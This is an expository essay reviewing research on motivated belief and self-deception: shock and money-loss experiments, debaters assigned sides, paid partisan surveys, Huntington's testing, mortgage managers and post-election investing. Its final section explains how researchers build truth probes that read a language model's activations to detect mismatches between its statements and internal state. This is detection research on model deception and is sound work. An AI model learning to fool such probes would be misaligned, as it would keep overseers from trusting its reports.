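In an additional experiment, 50 people did worse in series without any shocks than on the safe patterns in series with shocks. If fear had made them clumsy, they should have done best when there was no threat. The result makes sense if the threat inclined them to answer "safe", which is the correct answer for safe patterns.

Three online experiments replaced the shock with a possible loss of money. The table shows how much less accurate people were on threatening patterns in each experiment, and the low and high rewards for accuracy.

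| Task | Participants | Threat | Reward for accuracy | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tilted pattern | 60 | Shock | €1 or €20 | 4.1 |
| One tilted pattern | 221 | Losing money | £0.10 or £8 | 16.5 |
| Eight tilted patterns in a row | 426 | Losing money | £0.05 or £10 | 4.3 |
| More red dots or more blue dots | 407 | Losing money | £0.05 or £10 | 8.5 |

The higher reward did not significantly reduce the bias overall in any of the four tasks. Participants took longer over their answers and reported concentrating harder when the reward was high, which shows that they had noticed it. In the first three tasks, the extra effort did not make them more accurate, because the patterns had already disappeared.

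The dots stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, so people could count them. About half the participants said they never counted, and the higher reward did not reduce their bias. It did reduce the bias of the 38 per cent who said they sometimes counted. The few who always counted had little bias to begin with. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people do not weigh the comfort of a belief against the losses from acting on it, contrary to what Brunnermeier and Parker's model assumes, and that a larger reward reduces bias only if it leads people to gather better evidence.

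This may go too far, because the bias cost people so little. Engelmann and colleagues put the cost in the second experiment at up to 87 pence, but that figure covers only the threatening patterns. The same bias made people more accurate on the safe patterns, and the threat of losing money did not lower accuracy across all patterns. Making the reward eighty times larger still leaves the cost small if the bias costs almost nothing to begin with.

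A fifth experiment, with 600 people, described the same payments as either losses or gains. The bias was about 14 points when people could lose money from a sum they already had. When they could gain money instead, they leaned about five points towards the disappointing answer. They may have been hedging, since a person who correctly bets on the disappointing pattern at least collects the reward for accuracy. Hedging cannot explain the bias when people could lose money, because it would have led them to bet on the threatening pattern.

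Engelmann and colleagues avoided a problem that had affected an earlier experiment. In 2010, Danica Mijović-Prelec and Drazen Prelec asked people to predict which of two types of pattern they would see, then to identify the pattern after seeing it, and paid them for correct answers to both questions. People's identifications were biased towards their own predictions, as though they were reassuring themselves that they had guessed right. The bias was stronger when the prize was large and the reward for accuracy small than when the prize was small and the reward for accuracy large.

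Since both amounts changed at once, the comparison does not show that paying more for accuracy reduces the bias. Engelmann and colleagues add that people tend to see what they expect, whether or not they want to see it, and that the bias also appeared in a control condition that gave people much less reason for wishful thinking. When the threat was a shock, the threatening and safe patterns were equally likely, so participants had no reason to expect one over the other.

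### What explains the difference

Andreoni and Sanchez's receivers bet on a better opinion of their partners than they had stated, whereas the contestants, the cheaters and the people awaiting shocks bet on something close to what they hoped. The size of the payment does not explain the difference. In Xue's experiment, non-donors gave up most of their pessimism about other people on a price list where keeping it would have cost them about a cent, but a prize of twenty euros did not make people see a threatening pattern more accurately.

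It seems to matter more whether people can find a more accurate answer. A liar already knows the truth and can tell it as soon as lying costs her too much. Someone who holds only the distorted belief needs new evidence, and most of these participants could not get any, because the test was over or the pattern had vanished. The participants who counted the dots could find some, and the cheaters got it from their next two scores. Two studies that Engelmann and colleagues review fit this explanation. In one, rewards of up to fifty dollars did not correct football fans' hopes for their own team, since effort could not reveal the result of a future match. In the other, payment reduced the bias in what people remembered of feedback about themselves, which they could presumably recall if they tried.

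Telling people what is being measured could also protect a flattering belief. Andreoni and Sanchez disguised their bet as a choice about payment, while Schwardmann and van der Weele trained people to report their true probabilities. A contestant who knows she is stating an opinion of herself may defend it more than she would if she thought she was choosing between lotteries. But Xue's price list worked even when the experimenters explained what it measured, and Chen and Gesche's advisers kept their bias in a choice that was not described as a test of belief. Knowing what is being measured is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although it would be worth offering the Munich contestants a disguised bet.

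The participants' motives also differed. The receivers in the trust game needed only an excuse for decisions they had already made. The contestants and the people awaiting shocks could benefit from actually holding the belief, because the contestants still had interviews ahead and the people awaiting shocks had several anxious seconds to get through.

The timing of a motive also matters, even when the kind of motive stays the same. Gneezy's advisers and Babcock's litigants were both more biased when they knew what they stood to gain before they looked at the evidence. Yet Samad's non-donors, who also knew their motive beforehand but had the exact odds, showed no clear distortion in their bets. A motive probably distorts belief only when the evidence is vague, such as a half-remembered test, a thick file of documents or a pattern shown for a fraction of a second. People who know the precise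 odds can still say something convenient, but they will find it harder to believe.

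## Debaters and political partisans paid for accurate answers

Competitive debaters often argue for positions they did not choose, so a tournament can show whether a motive changes beliefs outside the laboratory. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, ran experiments at four international tournaments, two in person in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019 and two online during the pandemic. The 473 participating debaters came from 58 countries and debated 19 motions, including one regretting the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement.

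In each round, the organisers announced a motion and randomly assigned each team to propose or oppose it. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not do research. They filled in a short survey just before the debate and another when it ended about an hour later.

Debaters estimated how likely it was that a factual statement was true, and the statement always helped one side. For the motion on free movement, one statement was that more than 35 per cent of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters also estimated how likely the proposing side was to win at least half of the other debates on the same motion. Their own debate did not count, so their answers did not depend on how well they expected to speak. The researchers paid for accuracy on both questions, using the quadratic scoring rule. They also gave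 debaters money to divide between two charities.

The table shows how much more the proposing debaters favoured the motion than the opposing debaters did. The first two rows are in percentage points, and the third is in steps along a scale of nine possible donations.

| | Before, all tournaments | Before, in person | Before, online | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | 7.2 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
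| Confidence in the proposing side | 5.9 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 7.9 (online only) |
| Donations | 0.10 | 0.28 | −0.02 | 0.20 |

Before debaters knew the motions or their sides, the two groups had the same factual beliefs on average. The random assignment must therefore have caused the gaps in the first two rows. All of these gaps are statistically significant. Adjudicators at the online tournaments, who had no side to defend, answered the same factual questions, and their average answer fell between the two sides' averages.

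Hearing the other side's case for an hour did not bring the debaters' views back together. The factual gap narrowed by about two points and the gap in confidence widened by about one, but neither change was significant. The debaters had listened, since those online could think of 3.5 arguments for the opposing side after the debate, up from 2.8 before. On the second day of the online tournaments, they again answered the factual questions they had first seen before the opening round. The two sides still differed by about four points, although a wish to repeat their original answers should have narrowed the gap.

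Schwardmann and colleagues compared these effects with those in seven laboratory experiments, including the ones with advisers and litigants. To put the effects on one scale, they divided each by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The laboratory effects averaged 0.87 standard deviations and the tournament effects 0.18, or 21 per cent as large. But the tournament average includes the donations, which barely changed. The effects on factual beliefs and confidence were 0.26 and 0.23, not far below the 0.31 that Schwardmann and van der Weele found when they told people about interviews with employers. Laboratory researchers may also choose topics that produce large effects, and journals may prefer to publish studies that find them.

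The factual gap was about four points among debaters with more years of experience than most and ten among the others, but experience made no difference to the gap in confidence.

As Zhang and Rand argue, a shift like this need not be self-deception, because the debaters had just spent 15 minutes thinking mainly about one side. On average, they came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. A statistical analysis attributed 44 per cent of the shift in confidence to this imbalance, but only 14 per cent of the shift in factual beliefs. The other 86 per cent may not be self-deception either, because the analysis covered only the number of arguments, not their content. A debater who has been thinking about why British people might dislike free movement could honestly find the 35 per cent figure more plausible, even if she thought of only one reason.

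### A prize ten times larger

At the online tournaments, the researchers randomly offered 5 euros for some answers and 50 euros for others. The factual gap was 7.5 points with the smaller prize and 8.1 with the larger one. The confidence gap fell from 9.0 points to 5.0 with the larger prize. That drop was not significant, but the estimate is so imprecise that the larger prize could have removed most of the confidence gap or none of it.

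Even a 50-euro prize gave debaters little reason to be accurate. Under the quadratic rule, distorting an answer lowers the chance of winning by the square of the distortion. A debater who shifted her answer by the full 7.2-point gap therefore lowered her chance by 0.072², or about half a percentage point, which is worth 26 cents with a 50-euro prize and less than 3 cents with a 5-euro prize. If both sides shifted by half the gap, each debater lost 6 or 7 cents with the larger prize.

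These figures also assume that the answer was one the researchers paid for. Debaters answered 35 questions with prizes attached over the tournament, but the researchers paid for only one answer at each prize level. If about half the questions carried the larger prize, the expected cost of a 7.2-point shift was around a cent and a half. For the same shift to cost 5 euros on an answer that was certain to be paid for, the prize would have to be nearly 1,000 euros.

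Schwardmann and colleagues put the cost much higher, at 19 cents with the smaller prize and 2 euros with the larger one. They compared the debaters, whose answers gave them about a 65.5 per cent chance of winning at both prize levels, with the adjudicators, whose chance was 69.3 per cent. But a person would have to misreport her belief by 20 points to lose four percentage points, and 20 points is nearly three times the gap between the two sides.

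Uneven distortion could explain some of the discrepancy, because a few large errors lose more money than many small ones with the same average. Adjudicators are also experienced debaters who may know more, and they were not about to give a speech. The 2 euros therefore reflects all the reasons debaters were less accurate than adjudicators, including some unrelated to their side of the motion.

A debater who believed her own answer would not have expected to lose anything by giving it, whatever the prize. The larger prize could only have given her a reason to think harder, but she had five minutes for the whole survey and could not use her phone. We would expect this result if debaters held a single distorted belief, but also if they were exaggerating slightly and did not care about losing a cent or two.

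The debaters more likely held distorted beliefs than exaggerated on purpose, because exaggerating would have gained them almost nothing. The surveys were confidential, and the gaps were about the same when the researchers left out the one-fifth of debaters who had guessed what the study was about.

### Giving to a charity

The donations come closest to an action in these experiments, because the researchers sent real money to the charities. One charity was neutral, and the other favoured one side of the motion. For the motion on free movement, the second charity was a group that campaigns for EU citizens' right to move between countries.

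Before the debate, debaters gave slightly more to the charity that suited their side, but the difference was not statistically significant for all four tournaments combined. It was significant at the two in-person tournaments, where it was less than 40 cents, and there was no shift at the online tournaments. *Self-Persuasion* (2019), an earlier version of the paper that covered only the in-person tournaments, presented the shift in donations as one of its main findings.

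Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the online debaters rushed the question, which was the last and most complicated item in a five-minute survey that nobody supervised closely. They point out that the effect was significant after the debate, when debaters were under less time pressure. But that result combines all four tournaments. In an appendix analysis of the online tournaments alone, the difference after the debate was only 0.07 of a step, indistinguishable from zero. The overall effect before the debate also remained insignificant without 73 debaters who had skipped some of the surveys and so may not have taken them seriously.

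The difference between the in-person and online results could easily be due to chance, since it is only about one and a half times its standard error. A small effect at all four tournaments would fit the data about as well as a larger one that appeared only in person. The question could detect differences, since debaters whose own politics matched the motion gave 0.38 of a step more to its side.

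Even a clear shift in donations would have been hard to interpret. A donation has no right answer, and the debaters were giving away someone else's money. They could have come to like a cause more without changing their minds about any fact.

### Paying partisans

Schwardmann and colleagues paid all debaters for accuracy and randomly assigned their motive, which was the side they had to argue. Researchers who study political partisans cannot randomly assign people to parties, so they randomly assign the payment. Comparing paid and unpaid partisans shows how much payment for accuracy changes their answers, but not whether party loyalty caused the disagreement that remains.

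Partisans often disagree about matters of public record. US unemployment fell from 7.1 per cent in 1980 to 5.5 per cent in 1988, under a Republican president. In a 1988 survey, more than 80 per cent of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved, but only about 30 per cent of strong Democrats did.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked nationally representative samples about economic conditions in 2004 and 2008, including the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. George W. Bush was president, so Republicans had a reason to understate problems and Democrats to overstate them. Without payment, 39.6 per cent of partisans' answers were wrong in their party's favour and 28.1 per cent were wrong in the other direction. The study measured bias as the difference, which was 11.5 points. When partisans could earn one or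 two dollars for each correct answer, the bias fell to 6.1 points.

Payment therefore removed almost half of the bias, but the standard error was 2.6 points, so the true reduction could be anywhere from almost none of the bias to almost all of it. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) used different questions and samples and found that payment reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans by slightly more than half, which makes the first result more credible.

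In their second experiment, Bullock and colleagues also paid some people for answering "don't know", and the gap shrank further. Suppose that a correct answer to a question with four options pays a dollar and "don't know" pays 30 cents. Someone with no idea would earn 25 cents on average by guessing, so she should take the 30 cents. Someone who is 60 per cent sure of an answer should give it. Partisans who give up a flattering answer for a payment like this probably knew they were guessing, rather than hiding the truth or firmly believing a falsehood.

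Prior and colleagues found similar evidence without offering money. In 2008, they told some people that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as possible. This reduced the bias from 9.9 points to 3.4, while payment reduced it to 3.8. Few people determined to defend their party would stop because researchers asked them to be accurate.

However, the request hardly changed the share of correct answers, which went from 33.2 to 33.5 per cent, while errors that made the respondent's own party look bad rose from 28.4 to 31.6 per cent. If these partisans had known the right figures and hidden them, the request should have led them to give more correct answers. It seems more likely that many of them were guessing, and that the request stopped them from guessing in their party's favour. *Less Partisan but No More Competent* reports a similar pattern for people sorting statements into facts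 and opinions.

Some people seemed to know more than they had said. Across the two surveys, payment raised the share of correct answers from 32.3 to 36.5 per cent. In 2008, payment and the request reduced bias mainly among people who knew a lot about politics, and made no difference among those who knew little. The knowledgeable partisans had been the most biased when they had no special reason to be accurate, but they probably had at least a rough idea of the right answer.

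Khanna and Sood (2017) avoided some of this uncertainty by showing participants numerical data and asking which conclusion the data supported. Without payment, some gave a wrong answer that suited their politics even though they had the correct information, and participants remembered the data with little bias. These answers were not sincere mistakes about the numbers, but they were not necessarily lies either. Someone who distrusts the figures might answer with what she thinks is true in the world. Payment would make it clearer that the question was about the figures.

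### Disagreements that payment barely changes

Later surveys found that payment had less effect. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, Peterson and Iyengar (2021) let people look for information before answering, and concluded that insincere answers inflated partisan gaps only modestly. They used this design again in July 2020 to study beliefs about COVID-19 (*Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*).

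The later study included 1,447 Democrats and Republicans. Before each question, they chose an article from one of five sources, such as Fox News, CNN or a public health expert. Some then earned nothing for a correct answer, while others earned 25 cents or a dollar. Without payment, the average gap between the parties in how often they answered the COVID-19 questions correctly was 29 percentage points. The smaller payment raised the share of correct answers by one point, which was not significant, and the larger payment raised it by three. On other subjects, including immigration and climate change, the gap was 32 points. There, the smaller payment raised the share of correct answers by five points and the larger payment raised it by four.

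The rise in correct answers puts a rough limit on how much the partisan gap could have fallen. If the two parties are the same size and only the party that dislikes the right answer improves, a three-point rise overall is a six-point rise within that party. That would close about a fifth of the 29-point gap. On the other subjects, a five-point rise would close just under a third of the gap. Both are well below the reductions of about half in the earlier experiments.

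People's choice of articles also suggests that they were sincere. Republicans were 34 percentage points more likely than Democrats to choose a right-leaning source for news about COVID-19, and paying for correct answers did not significantly change anyone's choices. Someone who trusted the public health expert but chose Fox News for appearances had a reason to switch when a correct answer earned a dollar. Someone who already knew the answer didn't need to switch, but should have answered correctly when paid to, and few people changed their answers.

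The subject of the questions may explain why payment had so much less effect. Most people do not know the size of the federal debt, so they have to guess, and they can easily change their guess. In 2020, people had been hearing about treatments and death counts for months, often from sources that supported their party. They had also just read an article on the subject, so they were more likely to have an opinion they were willing to bet on.

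### What the remaining gap contains

Part of the remaining gap may still come from people expressing party loyalty rather than belief. A person who is certain of an unwelcome answer gives up a dollar by choosing the loyal one instead. But if she thinks the unwelcome answer is 55 per cent likely and the loyal one 45 per cent likely, she gives up only ten cents on average. A small payment should therefore do more to stop people from saying things they know to be false than to stop them from giving their party the benefit of the doubt. Peterson accepted that higher costs might reduce some partisan divisions further, according to PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020).

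Payment can also make people look less sincere than they are. A participant earns money by choosing the answer the researchers will mark as correct, even if she doesn't believe it. In the COVID-19 survey, the correct answer to one question was that the virus had not been made in a Chinese laboratory, which the researchers explain was the scientific consensus at the time. A Republican who sincerely disagreed could still have guessed which answer they would accept and earned a dollar. Her unpaid answer would then have looked like cheerleading, even though she believed it.

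These problems work in opposite directions, so the share of a gap that remains when people are paid for accuracy is neither a minimum nor a maximum for sincere disagreement. Malka and Adelman's critical review, *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022), discusses other explanations for partisan answers in its supplement, including uncertainty and rules of thumb that people use when trying to be accurate. Someone who does not know the unemployment rate might assume it is high because she thinks the president is incompetent. She is not cheering for her party, and she had no belief about the rate until the researcher asked, so if payment makes her reconsider, she has not revealed a hidden belief.

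Bets on the future avoid some of these difficulties. The political scientist Matthew Graham paid people for accurate predictions about the economy after Donald Trump won an election. Nobody could look up the answers, and participants had less reason to wonder which answer the researcher preferred, since later events would settle the question. Graham found no evidence that people had been answering expressively, according to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*. But forecasts differ from questions about the past, because two people can agree on today's unemployment rate and sincerely disagree about what a new president will do to it.

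People also seem to sincerely believe some false claims about the past. Graham and Yair (2023) concluded that belief in the claim that fraud cost Trump the 2020 election is more genuine than belief in other political falsehoods researchers have measured. They also note that expressive answers are common in some studies and absent in others, so no single percentage describes partisans in general. According to PoliSciData, Graham called for experiments that isolate why people give partisan answers, in a 2026 review of two decades of this research.

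Partisans who sincerely disagree aren't necessarily deceiving themselves. A Republican who watches Fox News and a Democrat who reads *The New York Times* could both be trying to get the facts right and reach very different conclusions because they trust different sources. To show self-deception, researchers would need evidence that the partisans' wishes had affected which news they followed or how they weighed it.

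The debating tournaments offer a hint about this, because the debaters had political views as well as assigned sides. Before the debate, when paid for accurate answers to factual questions, those whose politics matched the motion gave answers 4.6 points more favourable to it than other debaters did. Afterwards, this political gap was only 1.4 points, while the gap between the assigned sides remained at 5.1. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that debating kept reinforcing the assigned side, whereas many people were arguing against their own politics. If the political gap came partly from having heard different arguments, an hour of hearing both sides should also have narrowed it. But the narrowing could be due to chance, and the political gap before the debate was only 2.4 points when independent raters decided which motions were left-wing or right-wing.

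## Choices people make with their own money and health

Economists have used medical studies, property records and investment accounts to see whether people act on comforting beliefs when the stakes are high. A debater who skews a paid answer towards her own side loses a cent or two, but someone who plans her career around a false belief about her health, or buys a house just before prices collapse, can lose years of income. Because economists cannot control what people know or want in these settings, most of these choices have more than one possible explanation.

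### People at risk of Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually appears between the ages of 30 and 50 and kills people about 20 years later. The child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the gene, and everyone who inherits it eventually becomes ill. There is no cure, but since 1993 people have been able to find out for certain from a blood test whether they carry the gene.

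Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk and had not taken the test. Only about 7 per cent took it over ten years. The laboratory fee was 200 to 300 dollars, and only a fifth of participants said cost was an important reason for not being tested. Sixty per cent said they preferred to live with uncertainty.

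A person who openly prefers not to know is wilfully ignorant, in Holton's sense, and need not be deceiving herself. Participants' estimates of their own chances are better evidence of self-deception. They rated the likelihood that they carried the gene from 0 to 100, with nothing at stake. An investigator also examined them for signs of the disease but did not share the results. Investigators were at least 99 per cent sure that some of the untested participants had the disease. On average, these participants put their chance of carrying the gene at 52 per cent, and 11 per cent of them said they had no chance of carrying it.

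People with few signs estimated their risk at about 40 per cent on average. Oster and colleagues call this slightly optimistic because the risk at birth is 50 per cent. But the risk falls as people grow older without symptoms, and the study estimates it at about 37 per cent for someone in her early forties with no signs. The average participant was 42, so 40 per cent may have been about right. The clear error is that people barely raised their estimates as signs of the disease appeared.

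Oster and colleagues tested whether people acted on these beliefs by comparing their choices with those of people who knew whether they had the gene. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each group reported making a given choice in the past year than people who knew they did not carry the gene. The figures are adjusted for age, sex and education.

| | Pregnancy (self or partner) | Divorce | Retirement | Major financial change | Change in recreation | All five |
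|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, no signs | 6.2 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.2 | −4.8 | −0.6 |
| Unsure, strongest signs | 6.0 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Certain they carry the gene | 20.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 15.8 | 11.7 | 10.2 |

People who were unsure mostly behaved like people who knew they were healthy, even when their signs implied a risk above 90 per cent. The exception was retirement among those with the strongest signs, who may have known more than they admitted or may have been too ill to work.

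The results for family life are less informative. People who knew they had the gene were more likely to report a pregnancy, perhaps because they wanted children while they were still well, but the sample was very small. Marriage rates hardly differed between people who knew they had the gene and people who knew they did not, so marriage rates are not evidence of which outcome untested people were planning for.

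A person can reasonably act as if she is healthy without being certain of it. Suppose a woman thinks she has a 45 per cent chance of having the gene, and retiring too early would be as bad for her as retiring too late. She should keep working, because she is more likely to be healthy than not. If she privately put the risk at 90 per cent, she should keep working only if retiring too early would be at least nine times as bad as retiring too late. Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public which mistake they would prefer, and their answers split about evenly. The survey did not measure how much worse one mistake would be, but a ninefold difference seems unlikely.

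The participants' choices therefore fit what they said about their risk better than they fit a hidden, accurate belief. They seem to have held a single distorted belief, which persisted despite very high stakes. Oster and colleagues explain this with a version of Brunnermeier and Parker's model, in which people accept worse decisions in return for more pleasant expectations. High stakes need not remove such a belief if it is also very comforting, as this one would be.

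But the disease itself may have caused some of the error. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, point out that it damages brain regions people need to notice their own impairments. In one study they review, half of the gene carriers who developed visible symptoms were unaware of them at first, even though they already knew they had the gene. Klinowski and Paulsen also note that the share of people who said they had no risk was highest among those with the most visible signs. Under the economic model, this share should never rise with risk, but brain damage could easily make it rise.

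Comparing people's judgements of themselves with their judgements of others, as Chance and colleagues suggested for the cheaters, would not show whether the cause is neurological or wishful thinking. Patients with Huntington's disease can judge other people's abilities accurately while overrating their own, and wishful thinking would produce the same pattern. The best evidence against a purely neurological explanation is that people with only mild signs also failed to raise their estimates. But some of them may not have noticed the signs, since nobody told them what the examinations had found. Oster and colleagues allowed for this when they calculated the risk, but their adjustment depends on how often people who knew they had the gene noticed symptoms, and those people had more reason to look for them.

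### Mortgage managers and their own houses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into bonds and sold them to investors, a practice called securitisation. House prices in twenty large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 per cent. Many people later suspected that the bankers had expected the crash and kept selling the bonds anyway.

If securitisation managers knew that housing was in a bubble, they should have been careful with their own money. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) used public records to compare the houses bought and sold by 400 mid-level securitisation managers with those of 400 lawyers and 400 analysts who covered large companies outside housebuilding. The managers did not sell unusually often during the boom. In 2005, they bought about 12 second homes or more expensive replacements for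 every 100 homeowners, compared with 7 among the analysts and 8 among the lawyers.

Cheng and colleagues also estimated how each group would have done if it had kept the houses it owned in 2000. The managers' later purchases and sales lowered their returns by 3.8 percentage points, and the analysts' lowered theirs by 2.0. Managers who sold mortgage bonds had perhaps the strongest financial reason to believe in the housing market, and their trades lowered their returns the most, by 7.2 points, compared with 1.6 for managers who bought the bonds.

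That difference is consistent with motivated belief, but people who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to go into selling mortgage bonds. Cheng and colleagues also accept that someone who weighed all the available information fairly might have missed the bubble.

Higher pay could explain some of the purchases. The average income of managers who bought homes rose by 37 per cent between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with 16 per cent for analysts. But a manager who expected a crash should also have expected her bonuses to shrink, and so should have bought a cheaper house relative to her income. The managers showed no clear sign of doing this. When the crash came, they sold many of the houses they had recently bought, particularly if they had lost their jobs, so they do not seem to have bought them intending to keep them whatever happened to prices.

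People also buy houses to live in, and Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) objects that people who expected prices to fall still bought expensive homes. This makes any one purchase weaker evidence of what the buyer expected. The objection does less to explain why the managers bought more than the analysts did, unless the managers also liked large houses more. Cheng and colleagues could not see whether managers had protected themselves in other ways, such as by betting against the shares of housebuilders, though such bets were expensive and would have covered the risk poorly.

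The purchases are evidence only of beliefs about the housing market as a whole. In emails that later emerged in lawsuits, people in the industry called some of the bonds garbage. A trader could know that a particular set of loans was bad, lie about it to a client, and still sincerely expect her own house to gain value. In *What the Bankers Knew*, from the Tuck School of Business, Cheng suggests that the bankers may have been caught up in the excitement and blind to warning signs. If he is right, a manager who said in 2006 that house prices were safe would have believed it, so even a perfect lie detector would not have flagged the statement.

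### Chief executives who hold on to their options

A chief executive's pay often includes stock options, which give him the right to buy shares in his company at a fixed price. Suppose he can buy 100,000 shares at $20 each and the market price is $30. He could make a million dollars today by buying the shares and selling them. If he waits, he is betting that million on the company. His salary and reputation already depend on the company, and he can't sell the options or protect himself by betting against the shares, so a cautious person would usually take the money.

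Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, classify chief executives as overconfident if they persistently fail to reduce their personal exposure to their own company's risk. Their data covered 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994, according to Stanford GSB's *Executive Hubris Distorts Investment Decisions*. Overconfident executives' investment depended more on how much cash their companies had than other executives' did. Malmendier and Tate explain this by suggesting that overconfident executives overrate their own projects and think outside investors undervalue the company, so they invest freely when they have cash but are reluctant to raise money by selling shares at a price they consider too low.

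An executive might also keep his options because he has good private information, or because he fears that shareholders would take a sale as bad news. Executives with good information should usually profit from waiting, so their returns would help to test the first explanation. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* compares the measure with detailed assessments of chief executives' personalities. Those who held their options too long had many of the traits associated with overconfidence, including lower general ability. That supports Malmendier and Tate's reading, but investment also depended more on cash at companies run by less able executives. Some of these executives may simply have managed both their options and their companies badly.

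The measure does not include anything the executive said, but the company's published earnings forecasts could serve as stated beliefs. An executive who issues optimistic forecasts while cashing in his options as early as he can is probably misleading investors. If he keeps his options instead, he is more likely to believe the forecasts, though he could be mistaken.

### Elections, spending and savings

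Partisans who are paid for accuracy still disagree about some facts, but a dollar is little incentive to give up an answer that favors their party. Household financial decisions are a stricter test. After the 2016 presidential election, Republicans became much more optimistic about the American economy and Democrats much more pessimistic. If they believed what they said, some of them should have changed what they did with their money.

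Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou (2023), in *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending*, found large partisan shifts in expectations after the 2008 and 2016 elections, but no effect on household spending in administrative data. Kamdar and Ray (2023), in *Polarized Expectations, Polarized Consumption*, disagree. They argue from survey and consumption data that political affiliation plays a central part in both what households expect and what they consume.

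There is better evidence that some people changed their investments. In *Belief Disagreement and Portfolio Choice* (2018), Meeuwis, Parker and colleagues analysed the accounts of millions of American households with retirement savings. They did not know how anyone had voted, so they used political donations in each postal area to estimate its residents' politics. In the year before the election, households in Republican and Democratic areas changed their investments in similar ways. Afterwards, those in the most Republican areas raised the share of their savings in stocks by about half a percentage point relative to those in the most Democratic areas.

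This average is small because most people did nothing. Three-quarters of the effect came from investors who changed their share in stocks by more than 25 percentage points. If one investor in fifty moved a quarter of her savings, the average would change by half a percentage point. The average household in the sample had $138,100 invested, and a quarter of that is about $34,500.

The average also understates the difference between individual Republicans and Democrats, because every area contains both. If 70 per cent of investors in the most Republican areas were Republicans, compared with 20 per cent in the most Democratic areas, a half-point gap between the areas would imply a one-point gap between the parties' supporters.

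Republicans and Democrats often work in different industries, so the election could have changed their real prospects differently. Meeuwis and colleagues therefore compared people who worked for the same employer and lived in the same county. The difference between the parties was somewhat smaller but did not disappear. They concede that they cannot rule out every difference in preferences. Some investors might also have bought stocks to express loyalty. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that people choose investments partly for what those choices imply about their identity. Buying stocks for this reason would be a very expensive way to express loyalty, and hardly anyone else would see it.

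People can sincerely expect a boom without spending more. In the surveys that Meeuwis and colleagues examined, partisans changed their forecasts for the country far more than their forecasts for their own incomes. A Republican who expects the stock market to rise but doesn't expect a pay rise has a reason to buy shares, but much less reason to buy a car. The same investors' saving rates changed little after the election, and if anything those in Republican areas saved slightly more.

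Small effects may also be easier to detect in investment accounts than in spending data. A shift of half a percentage point is visible in the accounts of millions of investors, but researchers could easily miss an equally small change in spending, which varies for many other reasons. Retirement savers can also usually move their money without a fee, whereas a household may have already committed much of its budget to rent, loans and food.

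The investors who moved their savings probably believed what partisans said in surveys. Those who did nothing may have answered the surveys out of party loyalty, or they may have believed their answers and never looked at their accounts. Investors who had been active before the election reacted about three times as strongly as the average, which suggests that inertia kept some sincere believers from moving their savings.

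As in the paid surveys, partisans can sincerely disagree without deceiving themselves. A pessimistic Democrat's forecast may have been reasonable even though share prices rose after the election.

### Connecting what people say with what they do

Of these studies, only the one on Huntington's disease recorded both the beliefs and the major choices of the same people. Meeuwis and colleagues had to compare one group's survey answers with another group's investments, so the most outspoken partisans might have left their savings alone while quieter ones moved theirs. A pension company could check this by asking its customers for economic forecasts before and after an election, then comparing each person's answers with changes in their account.

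Assigning the motive at random would be harder, but a bank could do it by placing trainees in departments by lot. Some would go into mortgage bonds and others into, say, corporate lending. Researchers could ask all of them to predict house prices, then track the homes they bought. If the mortgage trainees became more optimistic and bought more than the others, the job would have changed what they believed. As with the debaters, part of the change could come from hearing mostly one side, so the researchers would also need trainees in the same office whose pay did not depend on selling the bonds.

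## Lie detectors and truth probes that read a language model's internal state

Economists can only infer what a mortgage manager or a chief executive believes, and a polygraph would not help them much. Researchers who study language models have better access, because they can record the numbers a model computes as it reads or writes a sentence. Several groups have used these recordings to build detectors for mismatches between what a model says and its internal state. When these researchers say a model "believes" something, they usually mean it as shorthand and don't claim that the model has beliefs in the way a person does.

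### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, called activations. A truth probe is a formula that converts one of these lists into an estimate of whether a statement is true. Researchers build one in four steps:

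1. They collect statements that they know to be true or false. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used 800 of each.
2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, often at the final token, because by then the model has processed the whole statement.
3. They fit a linear classifier, which gives each activation a weight. The fitting procedure adjusts the weights until the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones.
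4. They run the model on new statements and apply the same weights.

If a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, the probe's estimate that a statement is true is

1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)).

Suppose a probe used only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, and b was zero. A statement with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would have a weighted sum of 2.5, which gives a 92 per cent chance of being true. A statement with activations of −0.5 and 1 would have a weighted sum of −2, which gives a 12 per cent chance.

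Researchers often measure a truth probe's performance by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published an early truth probe in 2023. Around the same time, Collin Burns and colleagues found a way to build one without labeling statements as true or false, by looking for a pattern in the activations that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation.

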